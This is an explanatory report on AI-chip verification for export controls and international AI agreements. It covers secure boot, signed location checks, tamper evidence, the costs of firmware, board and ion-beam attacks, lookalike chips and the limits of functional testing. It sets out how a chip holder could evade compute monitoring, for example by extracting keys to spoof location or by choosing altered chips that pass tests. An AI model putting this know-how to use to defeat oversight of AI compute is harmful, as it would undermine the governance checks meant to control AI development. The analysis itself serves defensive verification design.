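# Can the Holder of an AI Chip Alter It Undetected? Tamper Evidence and Testing After Handover

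## The problem: one party checks the chip, the other keeps it

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most AI chips in the world's data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and a developer needs many thousands of them to train a leading model. The chips have to be manufactured, shipped, installed and powered, so governments can intervene at several points. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have also sketched international agreements under which states would limit or disclose their AI work. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to put under checkable controls than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects.

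Export controls and AI agreements both depend on facts about machines in somebody else's building. An export officer wants to know that a chip licensed for Malaysia is still in Malaysia. A treaty partner wants to know that a data centre ran the work it declared and nothing else. Some chips can already provide part of this information, but it is useful only if the chip still works as its maker intended. The party with the strongest motive to alter the chip keeps it in its own locked facility for years.

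The Recipient is the party that takes final custody of the chips, and the Verifier is the party that wants assurance. Papers on treaties usually call the Recipient the "prover", since it must show compliance. Harack and colleagues distinguish this cooperative verification from unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, which need no help from the state being checked. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether someone has altered the chips inside. Where one state supplies chips to another, Harack and colleagues judge verification possible today only with "political limitations", meaning that the sender must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse, because so much depends on what the receiving state can credibly demonstrate.

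### From design to data centre

A chip starts as a set of design files. A foundry, which for Nvidia's data-centre chips is mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and mounts each processor on a base with stacks of memory from other suppliers. The finished part is tested, then goes to a firm that fits it to a board and builds the board into a server. Carriers and distributors then get the server to the data centre. In the table, the Verifier is on the supplier's side, such as the US government working with Nvidia.

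| Stage | Who holds the device | What the Verifier can see |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designer | The complete design files |
| Fabrication | Foundry | Wafers, test data, samples to keep for comparison |
| Packaging and final test | Packaging and test firms | The finished chip, its serial number and its measured behaviour |
| Server assembly | Server maker | The chip on its board, if someone inspects it |
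| Shipping and resale | Carriers, distributors, sometimes several in a row | Mostly paperwork |
| Operation | Recipient | Remote reports, site visits, any device the Recipient sends back |

The Verifier's last chance to examine the device without time pressure therefore comes at final test or in the server factory. The handover that follows can be long and can involve smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes smuggling routes that the nonprofit C4ADS identified from transactions between 2022 and 2025, including purchases through shell companies and research initiatives, and shipments through third countries. C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs along regional trade routes and linked a further $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The party that ends up with a chip may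 have no connection to the party named on the export licence.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add the text of the Chip Security Act to the annual US defence bill. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export.

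A Verifier in a treaty between rivals starts from a worse position. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be examining chips that China had never held, with no earlier state to compare them with. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes this case throughout. It requires that verification work with chips already in service, since new AI hardware takes years to arrive. It also treats any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the relying party fabricated and assembled it at home.

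Either kind of Verifier needs to know whether the Recipient can alter the chip after handover, and whether testing can reveal the alteration.

Whether testing can detect an alteration depends a good deal on where the test takes place. In its own data centre, the Recipient controls the power supply, the network and the room, and can arrange all of them for the visit. The Recipient loses that control when a device is returned to the Verifier's laboratory, but the Verifier then learns only about that device. The Recipient has had time to prepare it, and it may differ from the thousands still on the racks.

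### What the Verifier relies on the chip to do

An alteration is worth making only if it changes something the Verifier depends on, which in most schemes is a few functions inside the chip.

When the chip starts, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls it. With secure boot, the chip runs firmware only after checking that it carries an approved signature. The chip also holds its own secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device signed a message. A signed report of the device's identity and firmware is called an attestation. The chip can also sign other reports, such as how much computing it has done.

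Checking a chip's location is one example of how much depends on its key. A server at a known place, called a "landmark", sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away, or less if the signal went through optical fibre. The Recipient can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Beijing and Singapore are about 4,500 kilometres apart, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore and cannot appear to be nearby.

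The inference holds only if the reply came from the chip. If the Recipient has obtained a copy of the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer on time wherever the chip is running. The timing would be accurate, but it would show the location of that computer instead of the chip's. Firmware that ignores the approval check, or a change to the circuit that counts usage, would similarly make other reports false even though their signatures were genuine.

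Switching the reporting off altogether is much easier, but much less useful to a cheat. Cankaya points out that if the Recipient disables the monitoring, it has to supply plausible output in its place, or the Verifier will notice the gap. The Recipient therefore has to keep the expected messages coming while the chip does something else. A Verifier that tolerates long silences, or accepts every excuse about network faults, loses this way of detecting cheating.

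### Resisting, recording and responding

Engineers use three similar words for protections against alteration, and the differences matter for what a later test can find.

A *tamper-resistant* device makes alteration slow, costly or difficult. For example, a thief with a grinder can cut through a hardened bicycle lock, though it takes time and makes noise. But a thief who picks the lock and closes it again may leave no sign that the owner can see.

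A *tamper-evident* device records an intrusion so that a later check will reveal it. For example, the button on a jam jar's lid pops up when the jar is first opened. The button does not prevent opening, and it works only if the shopper checks it and a tamperer cannot get a new lid.

A *tamper-responsive* device erases its secrets or stops working when it senses an intrusion. Some clothes shops use ink tags that burst and ruin the coat when a thief prises them off. No inspector has to be present, but the sensor must be working during the attack, so a chip in a crate may need a battery. A false alarm also destroys an honest owner's expensive product.

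One product can combine all of these, but they are not equally useful to the Verifier. Resistance delays tampering, while only evidence, or a response that leaves the chip visibly inoperable, leaves something for a later test to find. Cankaya regards seals and device fingerprints as useful layers but thinks full assurance against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, "if ever". He therefore assumes cameras, sensors or guards around the equipment for as long as it is in use. This is one researcher's judgement, which he published partly to invite correction from specialists.

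### Why detection need not be certain

If the Recipient cares about being caught, the Verifier does not have to make every alteration impossible, which it would be unlikely to manage. Cankaya takes the idea of a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary loses the first time a failed attempt is discovered, whereas an openly hostile attacker can keep trying.

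Write *G* for what the Recipient expects to gain by cheating, *C* for what it would lose if caught, and *p* for the chance of getting caught. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* / *C*.

A fairly weak test can protect an agreement if the penalties are heavy. If the holder would lose twenty times what it gains by altering the chip, it breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of detection, and any higher chance deters it. Even an excellent test achieves little when penalties are light, because a holder that would lose only as much as it gains would still break even if it were certain to be caught.

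How much a Recipient stands to lose if caught depends on who it is. A government that values the treaty it has joined has a great deal to lose, while a shell company set up to resell one shipment has far less and may have dissolved before anyone looks. The loss also depends on whether the Recipient can keep using the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip without giving them a way to switch it off. A smuggler's customer could therefore be found out and still keep the computing power.

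The Recipient can also lower *p*. Cankaya concedes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the verification system and use only the methods that have proved reliable. Chips suit this approach because a Recipient with ten thousand identical devices can ruin fifty while rehearsing and write them off as breakages. If it also knows which tests the Verifier will run, it can keep refining its method until an altered chip passes them, and the true value of *p* may then be close to zero however many devices the Verifier examines.

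A failed test could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the Recipient can always blame a malfunction, being caught has little consequence for it and *C* shrinks. But if the Verifier treats every fault as a breach, the agreement will not last long. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure that requires increasing levels of disclosure until it establishes either error or malice. He does not specify the procedure in the draft, and asks readers for suggestions.

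### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, with eight sponsors from both parties. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told Infobae that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course do it, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed this.

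The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the bill needed to be included in the final defence package. She cited people familiar with the negotiations. Congress had not yet released the package or voted on it, but it has passed such a package every year for half a century.

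The version Huizenga offered in June 2026 shows what kind of assurance lawmakers had in mind, though the final wording may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The definition includes on-site audits and inventories, the timed location check with a landmark server, and periodic statements from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for. The bill calls those statements "attestations" too, but they are a company's word about its stock and don't involve a chip's signature. An American company that relies on such statements must keep continuous control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal.

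The bill does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so the first generation of mechanisms can rely on whatever protection the chips already contain. "Tampering" in the bill covers any effort to disable, spoof, falsify or circumvent a mechanism, including methods that leave the silicon untouched. Within two years, the Secretary would have to assess how susceptible stronger methods are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. Congress would therefore be requiring the checks before commissioning the study of their weaknesses, which is defensible if the aim is to catch careless smugglers soon, but much less so if the opponent is a state.

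Nvidia has acted before the law requires it to. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia describes the software as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for US government audits. It says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it will continue to visit customer sites after shipment.

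The software is an open-source program that customers install on their own servers. It reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that the tool estimates location from this data and from network delay, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive the location of every customer's chips. When the tool was still optional, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it could do little against smuggling, because an operator could decline to take part. The new requirement removes that option for foreign neoclouds, at least on paper. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a starting date for the requirement or explained how an audit would establish location.

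The Recipient can modify any program that runs on its server. The chip's own signature guards against invented data, but according to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence offers cryptographic attestation on only two of the three Nvidia generations it supports, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper. The smuggled goods that C4ADS traced included the H100, which is a Hopper chip, and the A100, which is older than all three generations. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a server reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly install the software if it helped his customers get their chips approved. The tool may work well for customers like his, who have no reason to falsify data.

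Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November that his company had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed. An accurate count shows that the GPUs are present, but not whether each is in its original condition or who is using it remotely.

Infobae reports that Foster plans to go further next year by proposing a licence for operating advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. Alteration would then matter much more, because a Recipient that defeated the mechanism could affect whether the chip works at all, rather than just hiding the location of a working chip as under the present bill.

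### Distrust of the supplier

The Recipient also has reason to distrust the chip. The supplier, which designed it, could have hidden something in the design, and other firms that handled the device before delivery could have tampered with it. Engineers call a hidden malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. It may lie dormant until a trigger, such as a particular input, date or condition, activates it. A backdoor is any concealed means of access or control, in hardware or software.

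On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement, in which the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The statement does not describe any backdoor that Chinese engineers had found. Ten days earlier the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build in backdoors during design and later use special signals to control devices.

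Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors and give no one remote access or control. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they should not have any backdoors either. The denial may well be true, but a buyer cannot readily confirm it, because a dormant circuit does nothing noticeable until it is triggered. Cankaya says that proving advanced silicon is free of supply-chain attacks is an unsolved challenge, and gives this as one reason for verification that does not depend on monitors inside the chip.

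The Chinese inquiry also shows that one side's safeguard can be a threat to the other. Secure boot keeps the Recipient from loading its own firmware, but it also means that the supplier alone decides what firmware the chip will accept, and an update could change the chip's behaviour after purchase. A key that the Recipient cannot read protects the location report, but a wary owner sees it as a secret inside a machine it has paid for. Location checks, which Washington treats as an enforcement tool, were part of Beijing's reason for summoning Nvidia.

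Inspection brings the two suspicions into conflict. To rule out a Trojan, a Recipient has to probe some of its chips and probably destroy a few. Extracting a key would begin in much the same way, so a Verifier who found opened chips could not easily tell which the Recipient had been trying to do. A ban on opening chips would protect the Verifier's evidence, but the Recipient would have to take the supplier's word that they contain no Trojan. Cankaya proposes placing guarded monitoring equipment outside the AI chips instead of continuing to look for a digital chip that both sides trust. Each side would rely for its own protection on processors it made itself.

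## What a recipient can change, and at what cost

The Recipient gets an AI chip, or accelerator, as a silicon die inside a package, mounted on a circuit board in a server whose software controls many of the chip's settings. The Recipient can make changes at any of these levels. Changes closer to the die require more expensive equipment and take longer, but they leave marks that are harder for an inspector to see.

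| Level | What the Recipient can change | Equipment and skill | Possible gain | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and settings | Start-up and control programs, voltage, clock speed | Ordinary computers; skill in analysing software | False reports or a disabled check, repeatable on every chip of the same model | No physical mark; a different firmware record, if the chip still reports truthfully |
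| Board and memory | Components, connections, power supply, memory traffic | An electronics workbench | A replaced security component, or a way to disturb or overhear the processor | Altered solder, unfamiliar parts, small electrical differences |
| Package | Lid, memory stacks, separate pieces of silicon and the links between them | A packaging line or failure-analysis laboratory | Access to the die, or a substituted part | A disturbed lid or different bonding material |
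| Finished silicon | Individual connections and circuits | An ion-beam machine and detailed knowledge of the layout | A check that always passes or a counter that stops | Tiny cuts and deposits inside an opened package; perhaps no change in ordinary behaviour |

### Firmware and settings

Secure boot does not cover the drivers and monitoring programs on the Recipient's own server. But the Recipient could change the firmware inside the chip only by finding a mistake in the signature check or in firmware the supplier has already signed.

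Such mistakes are fairly common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for isolating sensitive work and attesting to a machine's state. It adds that Nvidia's GPUs use a broader-purpose processor instead of a dedicated security module. A processor with more functions generally runs more code, which gives the Recipient more places to look for mistakes.

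The H100 also has counters that record its operations and data transfers, which a Verifier might use to measure computing work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them weak protection against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging.

Finding a firmware flaw may take months, but exploiting it on another ten thousand chips takes almost no extra work. The Recipient may also be able to restore the approved firmware before an inspection. The supplier can usually repair the flaw with an update, and the Verifier can then require every chip to report the new version. An update can't repair a flaw in the circuits or in start-up code fixed permanently in the silicon.

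### The board and the package

Boards are much easier to alter than chips. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards in *SoK*, and put board features at a hundred to a million times the size of chip features. A technician can work on a board with a soldering iron and a microscope. Some firms may already do similar work in bulk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres.

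Good design limits what board work can achieve. If two chips authenticate each other and encrypt their messages, tapping the wire between them reveals nothing useful, and a substitute chip without the right key fails authentication. Harrison and colleagues conclude that sound design and careful implementation could have prevented most of the attacks they reviewed. But simple parts such as power regulators cannot run cryptography, so the Recipient can still use them to disturb the processor.

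The Recipient can carry out some board attacks without altering the processor, so a later examination of the chip might find nothing. Measuring the processor's power draw may reveal a secret, and a brief electrical disturbance may make it skip a check. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, researchers also defeated the memory encryption on AMD servers in 2025 with a device costing less than $50.

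If the Recipient does change the board, nobody knows how faint it could make the traces. Harrison and colleagues found little research on making board attacks subtle, and few physical measurements of how well proposed detectors would perform against realistic attacks.

AI accelerators increasingly combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an attacker may find a weakness where the chiplets join, and could then take them apart and reassemble them without touching the main die. Designers can respond by pairing the chiplets, so that the chiplets compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

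A central security chiplet may not be enough on its own. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) points out that such a chiplet has limited visibility into the rest of the package, so a malicious neighbouring chiplet could bypass it. That paper is about untrusted manufacturers, and a Recipient would have the added difficulty of taking a finished package apart without ruining it.

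### The finished silicon

Chip makers can correct a prototype with a focused ion beam, a machine that removes or deposits tiny amounts of material. A recipient could use the same kind of machine to change a connection in a finished chip. Other laboratory instruments can read stored secrets without changing the circuit.

Only a few organisations used to have these tools. In 1991 IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations with the most advanced equipment. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* calls the scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders now rent the equipment that once set funded organisations apart. Ion-beam machines and electron microscopes are also getting cheaper.

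A Recipient who rents the machine must still work out where to cut. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the Recipient normally has no design files. Harrison and colleagues say that finding the right transistors takes far more work than the equivalent task on a board. Extra layers and smaller features make the search harder, but they also make a successful edit harder to find. If the edit affects only a checking circuit, the chip may compute normally, and the Verifier may have to open and image it to detect the change.

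### What commercial designers leave out

In 2026 AMD published two security bulletins about its older 7-Series chips, which are FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase), not AI accelerators. In both cases researchers had shown that an attacker could recover protected configuration data by observing the back of the silicon die with specialised equipment. Most high-performance chips are mounted face down, so the back of the die faces the lid.

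AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) describes such an attack as outside the chips' threat model, the set of attacks the designers undertook to resist. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) takes the same position and tells customers not to rely on the confidentiality guarantee once someone else has physical possession of the device. For high-risk uses, it suggests tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

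AMD similarly excludes physical attacks from the threat model for its server processors. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers an attack on SEV-SNP, a feature that shields a customer's work from the company running the server. AMD placed the attack outside the threat model because it required physical access, but issued fixes anyway. TechRadar reports that in September 2026 AMD declined to issue fixes for a newer physical attack on servers.

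This is reasonable for most customers. A cloud company guards its own buildings, and most buyers have no motive to attack a processor they have paid for. Harrison and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Xbox One. Its designers defended every exposed pin on the board but did not worry about tampering inside the chip, because that would cost a player more than the price of several video games.

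The incentive to attack a chip changes when its holder is the one under suspicion and can gain the use of thousands of restricted processors. AMD's bulletins show that a chip can meet its maker's security claims and still offer a Verifier no assurance against its owner, although they do not show that Nvidia's AI chips have the same weakness. Ansari cites a RAND report that found a similar gap in the H100, whose security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

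AMD has announced chips with a protective sensor die over the back, but they belong to a different product line, and samples are not due until the second half of 2027.

### Can chip editing work at scale?

University laboratories rent out ion-beam machines for roughly $100 to $350 an hour. A single edit can take less than an hour of machine time, plus about a day of preparation. On this basis, jonathan h, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, has defended an estimate of less than $1,000 per chip. jonathan h has also advertised jobs at TamperSec, which makes protective enclosures for AI hardware and would benefit if buyers thought chips were easy to alter.

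The estimate is probably too low for an AI chip. The preparation time comes from work on a small microcontroller, and the researchers only read stored data and did not alter the circuit. The price excludes the cost of working out what to edit and of the chips ruined in the process.

Even so, cost alone would not stop a rich Recipient if one edit per chip were enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 10,000 of them would cost $300 million. If each edit cost $1,000 and took an hour, editing them all would cost $10 million and take ten machines, running day and night, about six weeks. If one chip in five broke, that would add $60 million. Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit thousands of chips individually, even for a state, but gives no cost estimate. The figures here support that claim only if there is some further obstacle.

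Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes one. He would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each die. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature.
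4. A valid licence raises the allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.
5. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the whole computation goes wrong.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie puts the security circuits right next to the ones they control, so that a mistake with the ion beam is likely to break the chip.

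Suppose the Recipient has to edit 1,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, or 10 million edits in all. If each edit takes an hour and machine time costs $100 an hour, the machine time alone costs $1 billion, more than three times the price of the chips, and ten machines would need over a century. A chip is also unlikely to survive that many edits. If each edit leaves the chip working with probability *s*, and the edits fail independently, the chip survives *n* edits with probability *s*ⁿ. About 37 per cent of chips survive 1,000 edits if *s* is 99.9 per cent, but only about one in 23,000 does if *s* is 99 per cent.

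Petrie also argues that the features on advanced chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools. This is less persuasive than the argument about the number of edits, because a label such as "5 nanometre" refers to a manufacturing generation, and the actual spacing of the wires is considerably wider.

That argument has weaknesses too. It assumes that the Recipient has to defeat the blocks one at a time, but one method may defeat them all if they share a design mistake, so Petrie would mix several designs on each chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against power measurement and electrical disturbance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that security hardware spread deep through an accelerator is hard for outsiders to audit, so a wary buyer would have more reason to fear a backdoor.

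The blocks are also only a proposal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with integrated protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s sooner would cost $120 billion. Petrie may well be right about future chips, but his argument does not apply to those already in data centres.

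### One altered chip or thousands

How much this matters depends on the Recipient's goal. To hide a whole cluster's work from usage counters inside the chips, it has to falsify the count on every chip. Doing that with physical edits would mean altering thousands of chips, and even a modest random sample would probably include one of them.

A recipient may need to alter only a few chips to evade a limit on cluster size. Suppose an agreement allows only small groups of chips to exchange data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how a recipient could split a training run between groups and alter a few chips to carry combined updates from one group to another. With so few to alter, spending $100,000 per chip could still be worthwhile, and testing a sample of chips would probably miss the altered ones.

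If every chip has its own key, a Recipient that diverts 1,000 chips needs to extract 1,000 keys to answer location checks in their place. It also has to avoid ruining the chips, since it wants to use them elsewhere. But if many chips share a key, by design or through a manufacturer's mistake, the Recipient only has to extract it once and can destroy the chip it came from. Petrie therefore recommends a different secret for each block wherever a design has to store one. His main design stores only a public key, which would not help a Recipient that extracted it.

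Unique keys do not help against a flaw that every chip shares. The Recipient might dismantle one chip, learn how its start-up code works, and find a mistake that software can exploit on all the others. Anderson describes a "class break" in car security, where reverse engineering of remote key devices led to a notable increase in car theft. The cost of physical work on 10,000 chips can therefore overstate the cost of an attack, if careful work on one chip would give the Recipient a cheap method for the rest.

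### Putting a different chip in its place

The Recipient could also replace the original chip with a lookalike, without altering the original. The simplest lookalike is a cheaper chip, or even a dummy, with copied markings. The rack would still look full while the original chip was used elsewhere. Many counterfeiters could make such a lookalike, and it might pass a visual count. But it would fail a performance test, and it could not sign a valid report without the original's key.

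A look-alike that performs like the original is much harder to make. According to Ansari, as of 2023 only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States could fabricate the most advanced processors. Those three states are therefore the clearest candidates to make such a look-alike, assuming each could get its company to cooperate. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of China, one that it is generations behind in key segments of chipmaking and another that its domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. A state would also need to obtain Nvidia's design files or reconstruct the design from finished chips.

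For export controls this is fairly reassuring, because the states best able to make a convincing copy are not the ones whose chip supply Washington is trying to limit. It is less reassuring for a treaty between rivals. If Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre, the United States could turn to the chip's designer and a domestic manufacturer to build an altered version from the start, with genuine packaging and valid keys. The device would show no signs of having been opened.

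A recipient could also replace the smaller security chips on a board, since making them does not generally require the most advanced factories. Harrison and colleagues recommend that the system authenticate every chip it relies on for security. A copy that looks right but has the wrong key would then fail at start-up.

### Practising on spare chips

A large Recipient can practise altering spare chips at little cost. Ruining fifty H100s would cost $1.5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the price of 10,000. The Recipient can also compare its altered chips with untouched ones from the same delivery.

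Practice also lets the Recipient choose which altered chips the Verifier will test. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of altered chips and the Recipient can run the same test. The Recipient alters 1,000 chips, sets aside the 900 that fail and installs the 100 that pass. If the test gives consistent results, the Verifier will catch almost none of those 100. The published detection rate of 90 per cent, though correct for altered chips in general, would greatly overstate the share of installed ones that the Verifier catches.

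At $30,000 each, the 900 rejects cost $27 million, or $270,000 for every chip that passed, unless the Recipient can secretly use them elsewhere. A Recipient that needs only a few bridges between clusters could pay that, but one that needs 10,000 altered chips would have to start with 100,000 or improve its method until far fewer failed.

The Verifier can make it harder to practice attacks by requiring the return of every broken chip, though this does nothing about chips bought through smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that accelerators stay in use for around three years, and argues that attackers would have to start again if each generation of hardware fixed the known weaknesses of the last. More varied designs would also limit how many chips one method could defeat.

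Practice helps the Recipient least against a test it cannot run itself. If the Verifier measured each device before handover and kept the results secret, the Recipient could not be sure which differences would reveal an altered chip. A supplier such as Nvidia could do this, but not a treaty partner that has never held the chips.

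## Functional tests and signed self-reports

The Verifier's simplest tests of an AI chip are to give it work and check the results, or to request a signed report from the chip on its own firmware. Neither test involves opening the package, and the Verifier can run both over a network on every chip in a data centre. But the Recipient can run most of the same tests on its altered chips beforehand and install only those that pass.

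### What functional tests catch

A functional test runs inputs through the chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. For an AI chip, the inputs might be large tables of numbers to multiply, since most AI work consists of such multiplications. The tester gets the correct answers from a reference chip or calculates them on another kind of computer. Unaltered chips can produce outputs that differ in the last digits if they add numbers in a different order, so the tester has to fix the order or allow for small differences.

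The tester can also time the work, fill the memory to check its size, and measure how quickly data moves between chips. A dummy fails these tests at once, and a cheaper chip with copied markings is too slow to pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing new devices with known ones if the Verifier doubts the designer's performance figures.

The Recipient has little reason to make a chip calculate wrongly, because it wants correct results from its AI work. It wants false results only from the security functions, so the tests have to cover those too. If an ion-beam edit has made the signature check always pass, a tester who loads only approved firmware will see nothing wrong, but one who also tries firmware with an invalid signature will see the chip accept it. Running a job of known size will reveal a usage counter that has stopped.

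Even a small change is easy to find if it is always active and affects the output. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018), which defends a tool for finding hardware Trojans, notes that a Trojan constantly leaking information through a standard digital channel would fail functional testing. The tool's functional tests need a circuit that always gives the same output for the same input, so the tester must leave out any random number generator. A faulty generator is hard to catch because no single output is wrong. This matters for security because some chips generate their secret keys from random numbers.

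### A change that waits for its trigger

A chip can pass every test it is given and still contain a hidden change. For any finite list of test inputs, an engineer could in principle build a circuit that answers them all correctly but behaves differently on some other input. To rule this out by testing alone, the tester would have to try every input in every state the chip can be in, which is feasible for a tiny circuit but not for a processor.

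Suppose a change stays dormant until one particular 64-bit value arrives. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all takes

2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 584 years.

A day of testing at that rate has about one chance in 213,000 of finding the trigger. If 1,000 chips contained the same change, the tester could divide the values among them and finish in seven months. But each extra bit doubles the number of values to test, so a 128-bit trigger would make the search impractical again.

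Not every Recipient could build such a trigger into the silicon. An ion beam can rewire a few connections but can't readily add the circuitry needed to recognise a long number. A state that manufactured a look-alike chip could include that circuitry from the start. A trigger in altered firmware would need only a short piece of code.

In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues distinguish hardware Trojans triggered by particular inputs ("cheat codes") from those triggered after a certain number of uses ("time bombs"). They assume a dishonest manufacturer, but the mathematics applies equally to a chip altered later. They prove that if a tester runs at most *T* tests on a single device, a device with a time bomb can pass them all and then give wrong answers to almost every new input. The circuit counts its uses and behaves correctly for the first *T*.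 It also stores those inputs so that it can repeat the right answer if the tester tries one again.

Tests reveal more about a change that keeps no count and has no memory. If such a change affects a fraction *w* of all inputs, the chance that *T* random tests all miss it is

(1 − *w*)ᵀ ≈ e^(−*wT*).

After a billion random tests, a change that affects one input in 100 million has about one chance in 22,000 of remaining hidden, while one that affects one input in a billion has a 37 per cent chance. A clean result from *T* random tests therefore limits any change to roughly 1/*T* of inputs. This may be good enough for arithmetic, where a rare error does little harm. It is much less reassuring for a signature check, because the Recipient chooses the input and may need to get past the check only once.

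### Better-aimed tests

Testers can improve their chances of setting off a hidden trigger by focusing on conditions that rarely occur in ordinary use, since a trigger is easier to hide there. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried this in *COVERT*, using simulations of small open-source processors. They ran standard programs on one design and recorded which internal signals rarely changed. A language model then wrote short test programs to cause the corresponding events, such as a memory access at a misaligned address. They ran these programs on two other processors, whose internal designs had not been used in writing the tests.

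A signal counted as rare if it was active, or inactive, at most 5 per cent of the time, and a similar threshold applied to groups of signals. The programs set off 253 of 304 rare events on the larger processor and 86 of 101 on the smaller one. When a trigger required several events, coverage on the larger processor ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in two other parts.

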